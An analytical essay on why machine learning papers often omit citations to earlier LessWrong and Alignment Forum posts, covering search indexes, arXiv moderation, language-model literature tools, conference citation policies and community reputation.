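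Authors may truthfully say that they did not know about a post, but this excuse is weaker for those who work on questions long discussed on the forums. A specialist in image recognition who arrives at an idea that someone once posted on LessWrong had no reason to look there. But someone writing a paper about whether AI systems would resist being switched off would probably hear about the forum discussions in a few conversations with others in the field. Ordinary care requires more of this author, and not knowing about the post does not excuse the missing citation if the author neither asked anyone nor looked.

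## Why literature searches fail to turn up forum posts

Some authors search for earlier work before publishing and still miss the forum post. This explains a missing citation only if they searched reasonably well and such a search would not have found the post. Outsiders can seldom check how the authors searched, but they can run a reasonable search themselves and see whether it finds the post.

A search can miss a post because the index doesn't contain it or because the query and the post use different words. Adding the post to the index or improving the matching solves only one of these problems.

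### What the indexes contain

People usually search for machine learning papers on arXiv, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. arXiv holds only what people submit to it, and the other two do not aim to cover discussion forums. Google Scholar collects articles from publishers, archives and university websites, and Google asks site owners for sites made up mainly of scholarly articles. Semantic Scholar draws on publishers, preprint archives and PDFs on the web.

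Google Scholar contains some forum posts. The most specific report concerns the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong that runs on the same software. Some years ago, its users noticed that Scholar was returning its posts, often under the wrong titles. One user, who works in search engine optimisation, restricted a Scholar search to the site and got about 48 entries, though the site had many thousands of posts. Nobody appears to have published a newer count, or any count for LessWrong.

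Users disagreed about how the 48 posts had got into Google Scholar. The search specialist thought that Google's software classified some posts as scholarly, while another user thought that Google had found the posts by following references in academic papers. If the second user was right, Scholar tends to pick up a post only after somebody has cited it, which is too late to help the first author who should cite it. Wrong titles also make posts easy to miss, because people scan search results by title. Websites can prevent this error by adding hidden tags that give each page's title, author and date. A developer of the Effective Altruism Forum said he was willing to add them.

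Whether gaps in Scholar matter depends on where researchers search. One forum user claimed that almost nobody uses academic databases and that even researchers mostly use ordinary Google. Several academics disagreed. One uses Google for the basics of a subject and Scholar for serious work in an established field. Another, who spent years writing evidence summaries for industry and government, recalled that these almost always left out anything that Scholar and the publication archives did not index. The academics' accounts are anecdotes, but they agree with the survey by Duede and colleagues, in which database searches came first.

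Ordinary web search does cover the forums. For many topics in AI safety, the first results are LessWrong or Alignment Forum pages, as another forum user pointed out when arguing that posts need no academic copy. But an author has to decide to run a web search as well as an academic one. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review that included grey literature (material issued outside academic publishing), ran its search terms a second time on Google, Bing and Yahoo and found 482 items there. Most machine learning authors are writing a page of related work, not a systematic review, so they have less reason to take that extra step.

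An author who suspects that a forum antecedent exists can also search LessWrong itself, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, has admitted that "Our search isn't amazing". He had spent five to ten minutes looking for comments there by the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found none, and couldn't rule out having missed some. This is weak evidence about finding posts, because looking for one person's comments is a different task from looking for an idea. Still, Habryka knew the site, the name and the topic, and an outsider with only a rough description of an idea would have a harder time.

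### The words an author would type

Wentworth's post on natural abstractions shows how much depends on vocabulary. Suppose that in early 2024 an author had found that vision models and language models represent the same things in similar ways, and wanted to know who had said so before. The author might have typed:

- do different neural networks learn the same representations
- representational similarity across architectures
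- convergence of representations in large models
- alignment between vision and language models
- universal features in neural networks
- contrastive learning and pointwise mutual information

None of these queries contains "natural abstraction", the name forum readers use for the idea. The post's title, *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, shares no distinctive word with them. The first query is almost exactly the subtitle of a paper that Yixuan Li and colleagues published in 2015. An author who finds a close match at the top of the first page, in the expected terms and from a known conference, has little reason to look at the second.

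The fourth query is also ambiguous. In research on representations, "alignment" means that two models agree on which inputs are similar, which is unrelated to the forums' subject. A search engine can't determine from the word alone which sense the author wants, and an author who sees results about AI risk will probably dismiss them as irrelevant. Someone who guessed the word "abstraction" would find other established uses, such as state abstraction in reinforcement learning, which means treating similar situations as one.

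The query that does work is "natural abstraction hypothesis", but a person who knows that phrase has already heard of the idea.

Following references backward or forward from the paper by Li and colleagues won't turn up Wentworth's post either until a paper in that line of research cites it.

Software that matches texts by meaning instead of by shared words would narrow the vocabulary gap. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that dense retrieval, which compares numerical summaries of texts, gives better semantic matches than keyword search but is less efficient on large collections. Dense retrieval might well put Wentworth's post near a paper on converging representations, but only if the collection searched includes the post.

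Anyone who repeats these searches today is more likely to find the forum posts than an author was in 2024, because people have since discussed natural abstractions and Platonic representations together. The fairest test would search only pages that existed when the paper appeared, but few search engines can do that reliably.

Some forum ideas go by names already in use elsewhere. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant posted a taxonomy of Goodhart effects, the ways a measure stops being useful once people or machines optimise for it. Goodhart's law was already a familiar term in economics, and researchers on reward design use it too. An author working on the subject would have searched for the right term, so vocabulary is a poor explanation for missing the post. The taxonomy also became easier to find once Garrabrant and David Manheim turned it into a paper.

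### Moving posts to arXiv

In 2022 a LessWrong contributor urged alignment researchers to put their better posts on arXiv as well, mainly so that Google Scholar would list them. More people would then read and cite the posts, and the citation count would attract further readers. An arXiv copy would also establish whose idea it was. The contributor worried that if an idea appeared only in a forum post, someone could build on it a little and claim all of it, on the grounds that forum posts don't count. The contributor conceded that most LessWrong posts don't belong on arXiv, but thought a suitable one might take less than an hour to submit if all went well.

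arXiv's moderators twice refused a forum post by Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, and Tom Lieberum. The post analysed grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. Nanda first submitted a PDF of the post, which the moderators refused as a type of content they don't accept, "Blog post". Other forum users blamed the format, since the work itself was solid and one of the moderators had apparently thought well of it. Nanda had meanwhile paid someone about $200 to typeset the post in LaTeX, the standard software for scientific papers. The moderators refused that version too, without giving a reason.

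Other writers described what happened when they converted their posts:

| Forum work | Effort to convert it | Result on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy | About 100 hours, shared by Garrabrant, Manheim and others | Accepted; 7 citations in the first year and 50 more since |
| Issa Rice's post on why people work on the theory of agents | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim | Accepted; no citations recorded a year later |
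| A series on modelling the risks of advanced AI | A few dozen hours of paid editing | Accepted; no citations recorded a year later |
| Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of grokking | A PDF printout, then paid typesetting | Refused twice |
| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Paid conversion to a PDF | Refused; Byrnes used another archive |

Manheim worked on the three submissions that arXiv accepted, so they reflect one persistent person's experience more than the usual odds. Their reception also weakens the theory that format decides acceptance. The moderators accepted the modelling report, which was not in LaTeX and used screenshots for diagrams, but rejected Nanda's properly typeset version. Byrnes got no explanation either, and could only guess that his single-column layout, jokes or mix of subjects had counted against him.

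Forum users also disagreed about how strict arXiv is. One complained that its moderators dislike independent researchers without a doctorate and had previously refused work on AI safety. Manheim replied that he had submitted without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with a paper he later thought too poorly researched for arXiv. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting took him under fifteen minutes and that he had never had a delay. People with a long record there may find it easier to submit than newcomers, who often need an endorsement from an established author first.

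Posts like Wentworth's have since become harder to put on arXiv. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review. A forum post that argues for a thesis and reports no experiments would probably count as a position paper, so its writer would first have to get it accepted by a journal or conference.

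Rice estimated that he had spent less than 20 hours writing the original post, although much of the thinking came from an earlier project. He logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and Manheim's share brought the total closer to 150. A writer who posts to get an answer from twenty interested people will rarely think that worth doing. The thread's participants knew this, and one of LessWrong's developers had built most of a tool to export posts as academic-looking PDFs before shelving it. Another researcher warned that automatic export probably wouldn't satisfy arXiv's moderators.

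The Goodhart paper's 57 citations don't measure what Garrabrant's post lost by being hard to find, because the paper differs from the post in more than where it appeared. Manheim extended the taxonomy to cover points on which he disagreed with it, and he and Garrabrant added diagrams and polished the argument. Manheim thought that the time spent on extra writing, figures and citations had improved Rice's post, but that the time spent on scholarly tone and margins had not. An author might therefore cite the paper because it is better than the post.

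An arXiv paper also looks like something people cite. Authors who hesitate to cite a forum post, because they think unreviewed work needn't be cited, will often cite an arXiv preprint that no referee has read either. The contributor who began the campaign listed this as a separate advantage. A jump in citations after a move to arXiv might therefore come from search, quality or appearance, and the Goodhart figures can't separate them. Two converted works had no citations after a year, so being in the index doesn't guarantee readers.

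A better comparison would use a text that moved to arXiv late and nearly unchanged. Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power is a candidate, since it circulated for more than a year before it reached arXiv. If citations rose sharply then, extra writing could not be the cause. The comparison would still have to account for the rapid growth of interest in AI risk over the same period, for instance by tracking citations to reports on similar subjects that never moved to arXiv.

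### Whether language-model tools find posts

Until recently, an author had to think of the right search terms and the right places to look. Since 2025, many authors have been able to leave both to a language model. Deep research tools plan a series of searches, read what they find, revise the plan and write a report with references. An author can describe an idea in a paragraph without knowing what anyone else calls it, which ought to help in finding forum posts that use unfamiliar terms.

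Coverage still depends on the kind of tool. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) separates general-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, from those built for scientists, such as Elicit, Undermind and Asta. The general-purpose tools search the open web, including forums. The scholarly tools work mainly from academic indexes and miss what those indexes omit. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a literature agent with seven sources, including arXiv, Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the medical database PubMed. None of the seven is a forum, so the agent could reach a post only through Google Scholar, which has thin coverage of forums.

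A safeguard against invented references can make this worse. *Distribird* (2026), a tool that finds published evidence for setting up statistical models, has an optional agent that searches the web for papers the academic indexes may have missed. The tool checks the agent's results against Semantic Scholar before accepting them. A genuine forum post that Semantic Scholar doesn't list would presumably fail this check, as an invented reference would. This suits a tool designed to find papers, but an author who relied on such a tool would not learn that the agent had found the post.

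An AI tool that follows an instruction to find only peer-reviewed literature will leave out forum posts, even if it has just read one. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) asked five tools only for peer-reviewed literature containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a term from meteorology, and checked the results by title and by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. Many researchers ask for literature in much the same way. The paper also discusses a suggestion by Poe and Dryer that AI-written reviews cite old classics and very recent work but little from the years between, because publishers' paywalls block the rest. If that is the mechanism, a forum post that anyone can open should be easier for a tool to reach than a journal article.

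The references a model can produce without searching also matter, since many people ask a chatbot for them directly. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on 166 papers from four leading AI conferences, with 3,066 references between them. The models, which could not search the web, received the opening parts of each paper with the citations replaced by numbers and had to suggest a reference for each number.

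About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions matched an entry in Semantic Scholar, and about 17% were works that the paper did cite. The suggestions that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references they replaced, and the preference for highly cited work remained when Algaba and colleagues controlled for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same tendency. Algaba and colleagues suggest that models see famous papers more often in training and so recall them more easily. If so, a model working from memory would be especially unlikely to suggest a post that no paper has cited. The study can't show this directly, because it used Semantic Scholar to decide whether a suggestion existed, so a real post absent from that index would have counted as an invention.

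These models are now old, and a current tool would normally search first, then choose which of the works it finds to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated that choice, using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. In each of 120 tasks, a model received 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of them. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the years were shuffled, and venues and citation counts were left out. A model with no preferences would cite each paper it received with probability 10/30.

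All eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, strongly preferred some papers over others, and they largely preferred the same ones. The most-cited tenth of the papers took between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, against 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Each of the 120 papers came up about 30 times, yet between 2 and 20 of them, depending on the model, were never cited. One shared pattern accounted for 68 to 73% of the variation among the models' preferences, so switching to another company's model changes which papers an author is shown less than one might expect. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the concentration above chance.

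Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks and showed no comparable preference. Their top tenth of papers received 18.9% of citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance on those tasks. One person did 41 of the 53, so this is a weak sample of experts. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any undetected preference is at most 7.5% of the average model's.

The models' preferences followed the content of titles and abstracts. When the researchers moved a paper's text to a record with a different invented author and year, the tendency to cite it moved too. The models favoured papers about core methods and theory over applied ones. Alemohammad and colleagues can't say whether the models absorbed the field's citation habits or share a judgement of what a citable paper reads like. If the second is right, a post with a chatty opening and no abstract would be at a disadvantage even after a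 tool had found it. That is speculation, since the study tested no posts.

It also covers only one topic and doesn't address retrieval. The preference appeared only because the models were limited to ten references. In trial runs without that limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, apparently at random. Conference authors often have unlimited space for references, so they can ask a tool for every relevant work and choose for themselves. The shared preference should matter much less when they do.

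Nobody appears to have tested whether these tools return forum antecedents. The common benchmarks would not show this, because they score a tool by how much of a human author's reference list it recovers, so a tool gains nothing by finding a post the author missed. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* criticises this practice and attributes part of the gap between tools and human lists to authors citing people close to them in the co-author network. By the same reasoning, a reference that only the tool found may be one the author should have included.

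Indirect evidence suggests that language models have at least some information about LessWrong. Raemon, who works on the site, reports in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day submit posts about having discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot, and suspects that the chatbots recommend LessWrong as a place to post about it. But recommending a website is a different task from finding the one post that stated a given thesis three years earlier.

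A direct test would take little effort. One could take papers with a known forum antecedent, give a search tool each paper's main claim in the paper's own words, and ask it to find earlier statements of that claim, once without restrictions and once with a request to include blogs and forums. A fair test would exclude pages that already link the paper to its antecedent, such as comment threads complaining about the missing citation.

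Until someone runs such a test, it is uncertain how far this explanation applies to recent papers. It remains a good explanation for work written before 2025, such as the Platonic representation preprint of May 2024, because an author in another field would then have needed the forum's own term to find a post. An author writing in 2026 can ask a general tool whether anyone has proposed an idea informally and get an answer in minutes. If these tools turn out to find most forum antecedents when asked, a failed search will excuse few authors who had access to them. It would still excuse those who used a scholarly tool and had no reason to think its sources were incomplete.

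## The belief that only reviewed work needs citing

An author who finds a forum post in time may still leave it out because nobody refereed it. Conference instructions seem to allow this, but they deal with three separate matters that people easily run together:

- The admissibility rule settles which works an author may cite.
- The diligence rule settles which works authors should know about and compare with their own.
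- The novelty rule settles which earlier works count against a claim to be first.

The belief that only reviewed work needs citing usually comes from stretching the rule that authors don't have to search for unreviewed work. People go from thinking they don't have to look for a forum post to thinking they don't have to cite one they've found. But an author can think nobody has to search for unreviewed sources and still accept them in a reference list, and a reviewer can excuse authors for not knowing about a preprint and still tell them that their idea isn't new.

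### What the conferences ask of authors

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, comes closest to endorsing the reviewed-work rule. Its 2026 reviewer guide does not count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue, so authors need not compare their work with papers that exist only there and "may be excused for not knowing" them. This limits how thoroughly authors must search the literature, but the same passage strongly encourages them to cite such papers if they are aware of them. Anyone who remembers only the first half will come away believing that only reviewed work needs citing. Reviewers may tell authors about an arXiv paper but can't reject a submission for lacking the comparison. In response to a question about citing one's own preprints, ICLR's 2027 author guidelines tell authors to cite all related work.

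The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, treats arXiv papers and published ones alike. Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 count as contemporaneous, so they can't be the reason for rejecting a submission, though authors should still cite and discuss them. Older papers count as prior work. So does any paper that influenced the submission, whatever its date, and authors must cite it. This is mainly a novelty rule, and it is stricter than anything at ICLR, where an author who misses a three-year-old arXiv paper has an excuse that NeurIPS doesn't offer.

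ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, does not settle whether authors must cite unreviewed work. Authors need not discuss work made public less than two months before the deadline. For older work that has not yet passed review, the organisers ask for good judgement and refer people to the best practices of the subfield. They also tell reviewers that citing every related work is often unnecessary, and to consider whether an omitted work would change the paper's conclusions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced their work, whatever the subfield.

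The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) starts with the broadest duty of the four. Authors should in principle cite all relevant prior work "regardless of when and how" it reached the community, and must credit whatever influenced them. But while authors should know the refereed literature, reviewers may excuse them for not knowing all unpublished work, especially if it is recent or not widely cited. ACL asks reviewers who know of an uncited preprint to point it out and, in general, not to penalise the authors.

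These instructions give different answers for a forum post that appeared years before the paper, supposing that reviewers treat the post like an arXiv paper:

| Conference | Authors did not know the post | Authors knew the post | Reviewers notice the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Excused | Strongly encouraged to cite it | Cannot reject for the missing comparison |
| NeurIPS | No special allowance for unreviewed work | Expected to cite it | Treat it like an omitted published paper |
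| ICML | Depends on the subfield | Depends on the subfield, unless the post influenced the work | Ask whether it would change the conclusions |
| ACL | Often excused | Expected to cite it | Point it out, usually without a penalty |

None of the four venues forbids or discourages citing unreviewed work. None tells authors they may omit unreviewed work they know is relevant, either, though ICLR only encourages them to cite it.

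The table rests on a large assumption, because these passages mention papers, preprints and arXiv, but never blogs or forums. ACL comes closest to covering them, since its anonymity rules define a preprint as any non-refereed paper posted online, on arXiv or elsewhere. A long technical post with results might fit that definition, but a page of conjecture probably would not. An author who wants to exclude posts can therefore argue that they aren't papers, which is a different argument from saying that nobody reviewed them.

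ICML has a citation test that doesn't depend on what counts as a paper, although it applies only to authors who submit several papers at once. ICML asks them to imagine a reader skimming two of their papers side by side. If the reader would wonder how the two differ, each paper must cite and discuss the other. A reader who skimmed Wentworth's post on natural abstractions beside the Platonic representation paper would wonder how they differ.

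Some reviewers work from a narrower version of these rules. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL conferences, gives its reviewers a list of common but weak criticisms. Under its guidelines, a missing reference is a problem only if the work was published at least three months before the deadline, and publishing is "not the same as 'put on arXiv'". Reviewers should list any other missing references as suggestions. If they say a result isn't new, they must name the earlier work. Someone trained on this list could easily conclude that citing unreviewed work is optional, even though the ACL policy behind it starts from a duty to cite everything relevant.

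### From the rule to a missing citation

The belief that only reviewed work needs citing explains a missing citation only if the authors knew of the forum post, or suspected that something like it existed, and considered it unreviewed. They must also have held this belief and left the post out because of it, which means they would have cited the same idea if it had appeared in a refereed paper.

This belief can also lead authors to leave out a post they don't know about. People who think only refereed work counts have no reason to search a forum, so they never learn what is there. To readers, the omission looks the same as one caused by ignorance or a failed search, but better indexing won't help authors who have already decided not to look.

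The best evidence on what researchers believe is old and comes from one field. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) covers 623 complete responses from researchers in language technology, about a fifth of the ACL's membership. Of the respondents, 86% read preprints at least sometimes, but only 54% cited them at least sometimes.

The survey also asked the 282 people who tended not to cite preprints why. Of these, 93% said they would rather cite a published version if one was available. ACL's policy endorses this preference, which gives no reason to omit a post that has no published version. Fifty-one responses gave other reasons, mostly doubts about the papers' reliability because nobody had reviewed them. So between 26 and 51 people, at most 8% of the sample, stated something like the reviewed-work rule in their own words. The true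 share was probably higher, since people often tick the listed reasons without writing in their own.

Doubting a preprint's reliability is not quite the same as believing that only reviewed work needs citing, because the doubt is about whether the preprint can support a claim, not whether its ideas deserve credit.

Among people who uploaded their own papers as preprints at least sometimes, 47% often cited preprints, compared with 11% of those who seldom or never uploaded. Authors seem to cite the kinds of work that they and their colleagues produce. If the same holds for forums, people who don't post there will be slow to cite posts, whatever they think of peer review.

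Authors who don't believe the rule might still follow it because they expect reviewers to apply it. In the survey, only 14% of the reviewers said they would penalise a paper for not citing a very relevant preprint, while around 40% would comment without changing their recommendation. Some wrote that they penalised papers that cited preprints extensively. An author who expects such a reviewer risks little by leaving out an unreviewed source.

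These answers predate most of the field's growth, and preprints are now much more common in language research. They also concern preprints, which look more like papers than forum posts do. Nobody appears to have asked machine learning authors the same questions about forum posts.

### Unreviewed work that everyone cites

The main difficulty with this explanation is that machine learning authors routinely cite unreviewed work. For years the usual reference for RMSProp, a popular method for training neural networks, was a set of slides from Geoffrey Hinton's online course. OpenAI released its 2019 report on GPT-2 as a PDF on its website, and it became one of the most cited documents in the field without appearing at any conference. Researchers regularly cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on his personal website, for the claim that general methods that exploit computing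 power work best in the long run. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also cites unreviewed sources.

Authors cite forum posts too. In August 2020, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described the logit lens, a way of seeing what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each producing a vector $h_\ell$ for every position in the text. Normally only the last of these is converted into scores for the possible next words. The logit lens applies the same final conversion to the earlier ones:

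$$\text{scores at layer } \ell = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's last normalisation step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into word scores. The post showed that GPT-2's guesses often become sensible in the middle layers and then gradually approach the final answer.

Three years later, Nora Belrose and colleagues presented their "tuned lens" as a refinement of the technique, adding a small trained correction at each layer, and credited the post. They had links to the alignment community, so they were likely to know the post, but the technique also spread well beyond that community. Chris Wendler and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, used it to examine whether multilingual models work internally in English, and their ACL 2024 paper cites the pseudonymous LessWrong user as the source of their method.

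Causal scrubbing is a second case. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it on the Alignment Forum in December 2022 as a way to test explanations of what happens inside a network. An explanation implies that some internal values don't matter, or that values from certain other inputs could replace them. The tester makes those replacements and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If much of it is lost, the explanation has missed something. Arthur Conmy and colleagues discussed causal scrubbing and compared their own method with related ones in a 2023 NeurIPS paper on automatically finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

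The reviewed-work rule, taken literally, doesn't describe how authors in this field behave. Perhaps they follow a narrower rule that admits some unreviewed work and keeps out most forum posts. Four candidates suggest themselves, and each would draw the line somewhere different:

| Unreviewed work | Named author | Experiments | Laid out as a paper | DOI or arXiv number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 report (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
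| *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logit lens post (2020) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing post (2022) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Natural abstraction post (2021) | Yes | No | No | No |

A stable identifier can't be the test for whether to cite a work, because none of the five has one. A web page can change or vanish, which is a fair reason to prefer an arXiv version where there is one, but authors cite web pages anyway. The test can't be a named author or the form of a paper either, because the logit lens has neither. Sutton's essay, which is little more than a page long, also lacks the form of a paper.

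Whether a post reports experiments is a better explanation. It separates the two widely cited forum posts from Wentworth's, and it fits the sceptic's view that the scientific work lies in testing an idea. But *The Bitter Lesson* is an exception, since it has no experiments of its own and matches the natural abstraction post in every column. Another exception is *Simulators*, a long conceptual essay posted on LessWrong by a pseudonymous author, which Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds cite in a 2023 Nature article on role play in language models. They worked close to the people who developed that idea, so the citation may reflect acquaintance more than any rule.

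The cited works all have names that other researchers already use. Anyone who runs the logit lens has to call it something, and readers will want to know where it came from. "The Bitter Lesson" has become shorthand for Sutton's argument. An author who borrows the name or the method can hardly avoid citing the source, but nothing prompts a citation when a paper reaches the same thesis as an old post in different words, and the paper reads perfectly well without one.

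If this is right, authors cite forum posts when they use something from them and rarely when a post merely came first. That would account for the logit lens and the natural abstraction post without any belief about peer review. It could be checked by comparing posts of similar prominence, since those that introduced a named method should be cited much more often than those that argued for a thesis. The few cases here can't confirm it because they are all famous, and the many forum methods that nobody cites would not have come to mind.

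Some authors may still leave forum posts uncited because they believe only reviewed work needs citing. But someone who cites company reports and considers forum posts unworthy of citation is applying a different standard, perhaps the reputation of the source. A paper that cites blog posts but omits a relevant forum post is therefore poor evidence for the reviewed-work rule. A paper that cites only refereed work is at least consistent with it.

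### A review that excludes the forums by method

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) say they followed this rule in *AI Safety for Everyone*, which set out to show that research on AI safety covers much more than the risk of human extinction. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed literature, for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. To catch influential work outside the databases, they also followed references from 11 well-known papers, which added 117 more. They kept 383 after screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts.

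Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list as a limitation that their review leaves out discussions and unreviewed work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They call these sites central platforms for AI safety within certain communities and write that a truly comprehensive analysis would include a detailed study of their content.

This is a good way to leave something out, because the reader knows what is missing and why, and can judge how much it matters. The omission has little bearing on the claim that a great deal of practical safety research exists, since 383 papers are enough to establish that. But it matters more for any impression of how the field divides its attention, because the search excluded a place where people argue at length about extinction. The reviewers ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

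The paper is limited evidence about ordinary citation. A systematic review needs a boundary that other people can reproduce, and a database search provides one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were deciding which documents to count, and they did not claim to have originated the ideas in them. They left out the forums but did not exclude all unreviewed work, since they used references to add arXiv papers that were influential in the literature they started from.

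Such exclusions can still cause missing citations later, because newcomers who start from surveys adopt the surveys' scope and may forget the paragraph on limitations.

### Peer review as a shared body of work

The reviewed-work rule may come from convenience or a misreading of conference instructions, but some researchers defend peer review on better grounds. In an argument on Twitter with LessWrong's Oliver Habryka, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it as a way for a field to maintain a shared body of work. Habryka replied that academia has no monopoly on knowledge.

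Hadfield-Menell's point is a strong defence of a diligence rule. Nobody can read everything on the internet, so everyone would break a duty to know all of it. A bounded literature gives authors something they can be expected to know, and gives reviewers a common basis for judging what is new. In the same argument, Hadfield-Menell observed that an academic paper is fixed once written and that it usually doesn't matter who wrote it. On a forum, writers edit their posts, corrections can appear far down in the comments, and readers who weren't there may not know which version of an argument its supporters now hold.

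Review doesn't guarantee the quality of that shared body. Refereed papers can ignore each other for years without any reviewer objecting, as the comparison between reward models and evaluation metrics showed. A stable text doesn't require referees either, since arXiv keeps every version of an unreviewed paper.

Habryka's reply is about credit. If somebody stated an idea clearly in a public post in 2021, no later decision by a conference changes who said it first. An author who knows about the post and doesn't cite it misleads readers, even if the field had good reason not to require a search for it. The two positions are compatible because a field can limit what its members have to search and still require them to acknowledge what they find, as ACL's policy roughly does.

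David Krueger, who collected alignment researchers' reasons for not submitting papers, puts the burden on the people who post. He objects when they describe academic standards of presentation and rigour as "jumping through hoops". He grants that there is an element of that, but says the standards have value for the academic community. He also offers what he calls a cynical thought, that not publishing builds a moat around one's research, because outsiders must talk to the people who did it and nobody better qualified will compete. He adds that he isn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

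Several forum users disputed that the forum is closed off from academia. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas journals often charge for access and publish in a less readable format. Another believed people who said academic writing isn't worth the time. A full-time alignment researcher who works on neuroscience estimated that, for some projects, getting results into a conference could halve the amount of research done. He expected good ideas to spread gradually anyway, through alignment researchers in computer science departments.

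That expectation is a weak point in the case for staying on the forums, because ideas that spread through other people tend to arrive without their sources. One commenter in the thread shared the fear that an idea written up only on LessWrong can be stolen, and expected its writer to get fewer citations. Another argued that people who consider only their own interests will publish too little, because publication is a public good that mostly benefits others. The same commenter suspected that some forum work feels like progress only because no referee has pointed out that it duplicates published work.

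A forum writer who follows Krueger's advice removes the excuse for not citing the work. But the advice is hard to follow for someone with a short conceptual post, because arXiv refuses some submissions and now requires position papers to pass review first. A source still needs citing if its writer chose not to publish it, though it is more understandable if an outsider didn't know about it.

Individual cases have an easier remedy. Reviews for ICLR 2027 come out on 29 October 2026, and until 11 November anyone with an account can comment publicly on a submission while its authors can still revise it. Commenters from outside the review process can't be anonymous, which may deter people who post under pseudonyms. A forum writer who is willing to be named could link the post and explain which claim it anticipates. Under ICLR's guidance, the authors could then no longer excuse a missing citation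 by saying they didn't know about the post.

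## Distance from the rationalist and effective-altruist communities

Some authors who know of a forum post, and who often cite other unreviewed work, may leave the post out because of the people associated with the site.

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well, which he published on a shared blog and then on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had already founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he came to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to align it. Effective altruism began at about the same time, largely among philosophers in Oxford interested in charitable giving. It first became known for bednets and deworming programmes, but many of its members later prioritised preventing human extinction. Its donors now pay for much AI safety research. One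 of them, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from the same donor. The two communities overlap, but many people belong to only one.

Distance from these communities explains a missing citation only if the authors knew of the post or missed it because they avoided the forums. They must also have wanted to keep away from the people there, and have been willing to cite the same text if it had appeared somewhere else, such as a professor's blog.

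### Reputation, aversion and principle

People keep their distance for different reasons, and the reasons predict different behaviour.

An author with nothing against LessWrong may fear that citing it will harm their reputation. Transformer reports David Krueger saying that until quite recently most colleagues dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger has also written on LessWrong that some of the site's favourite claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", lead established academics to place its users on "mount stupid", the point in popular drawings of the Dunning-Kruger effect where people know least and feel most confident. The site also hosts posts about transhumanism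 and eugenics, and an author may not want a citation to lead readers to them.

An author who fears that citing a forum post would hurt their reputation would probably avoid even criticising it in print, since that would put the same link in the reference list. They might instead cite an arXiv version or a professor who has said something similar. Regular forum readers could have the same fear, and might link to a post on their own blog but leave it out of a conference submission.

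Personal aversion usually follows a bad experience, though not necessarily a quarrel. In an older thread on the Alignment Forum, a researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley said that the forum's audience held assumptions he didn't share. He kept posting, but he knew of machine learning researchers who cared about safety and had decided not to engage with that outlook because it seemed unproductive. People who dislike a site also tend not to cite it, mostly because they stop reading it. After a few years they don't know what is on it, so they leave it out through ignorance, even if dislike caused the ignorance. They may still cite forum writers they respect.

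Principled objectors think the communities' ideas are wrong or dangerous. The best-known statement of this view is a 2024 article in the journal First Monday by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that researchers should instead build well-defined systems for specific tasks. Supporters of the communities reply that the bundle lumps together people who disagree, and that sharing intellectual ancestors doesn't make a position false.

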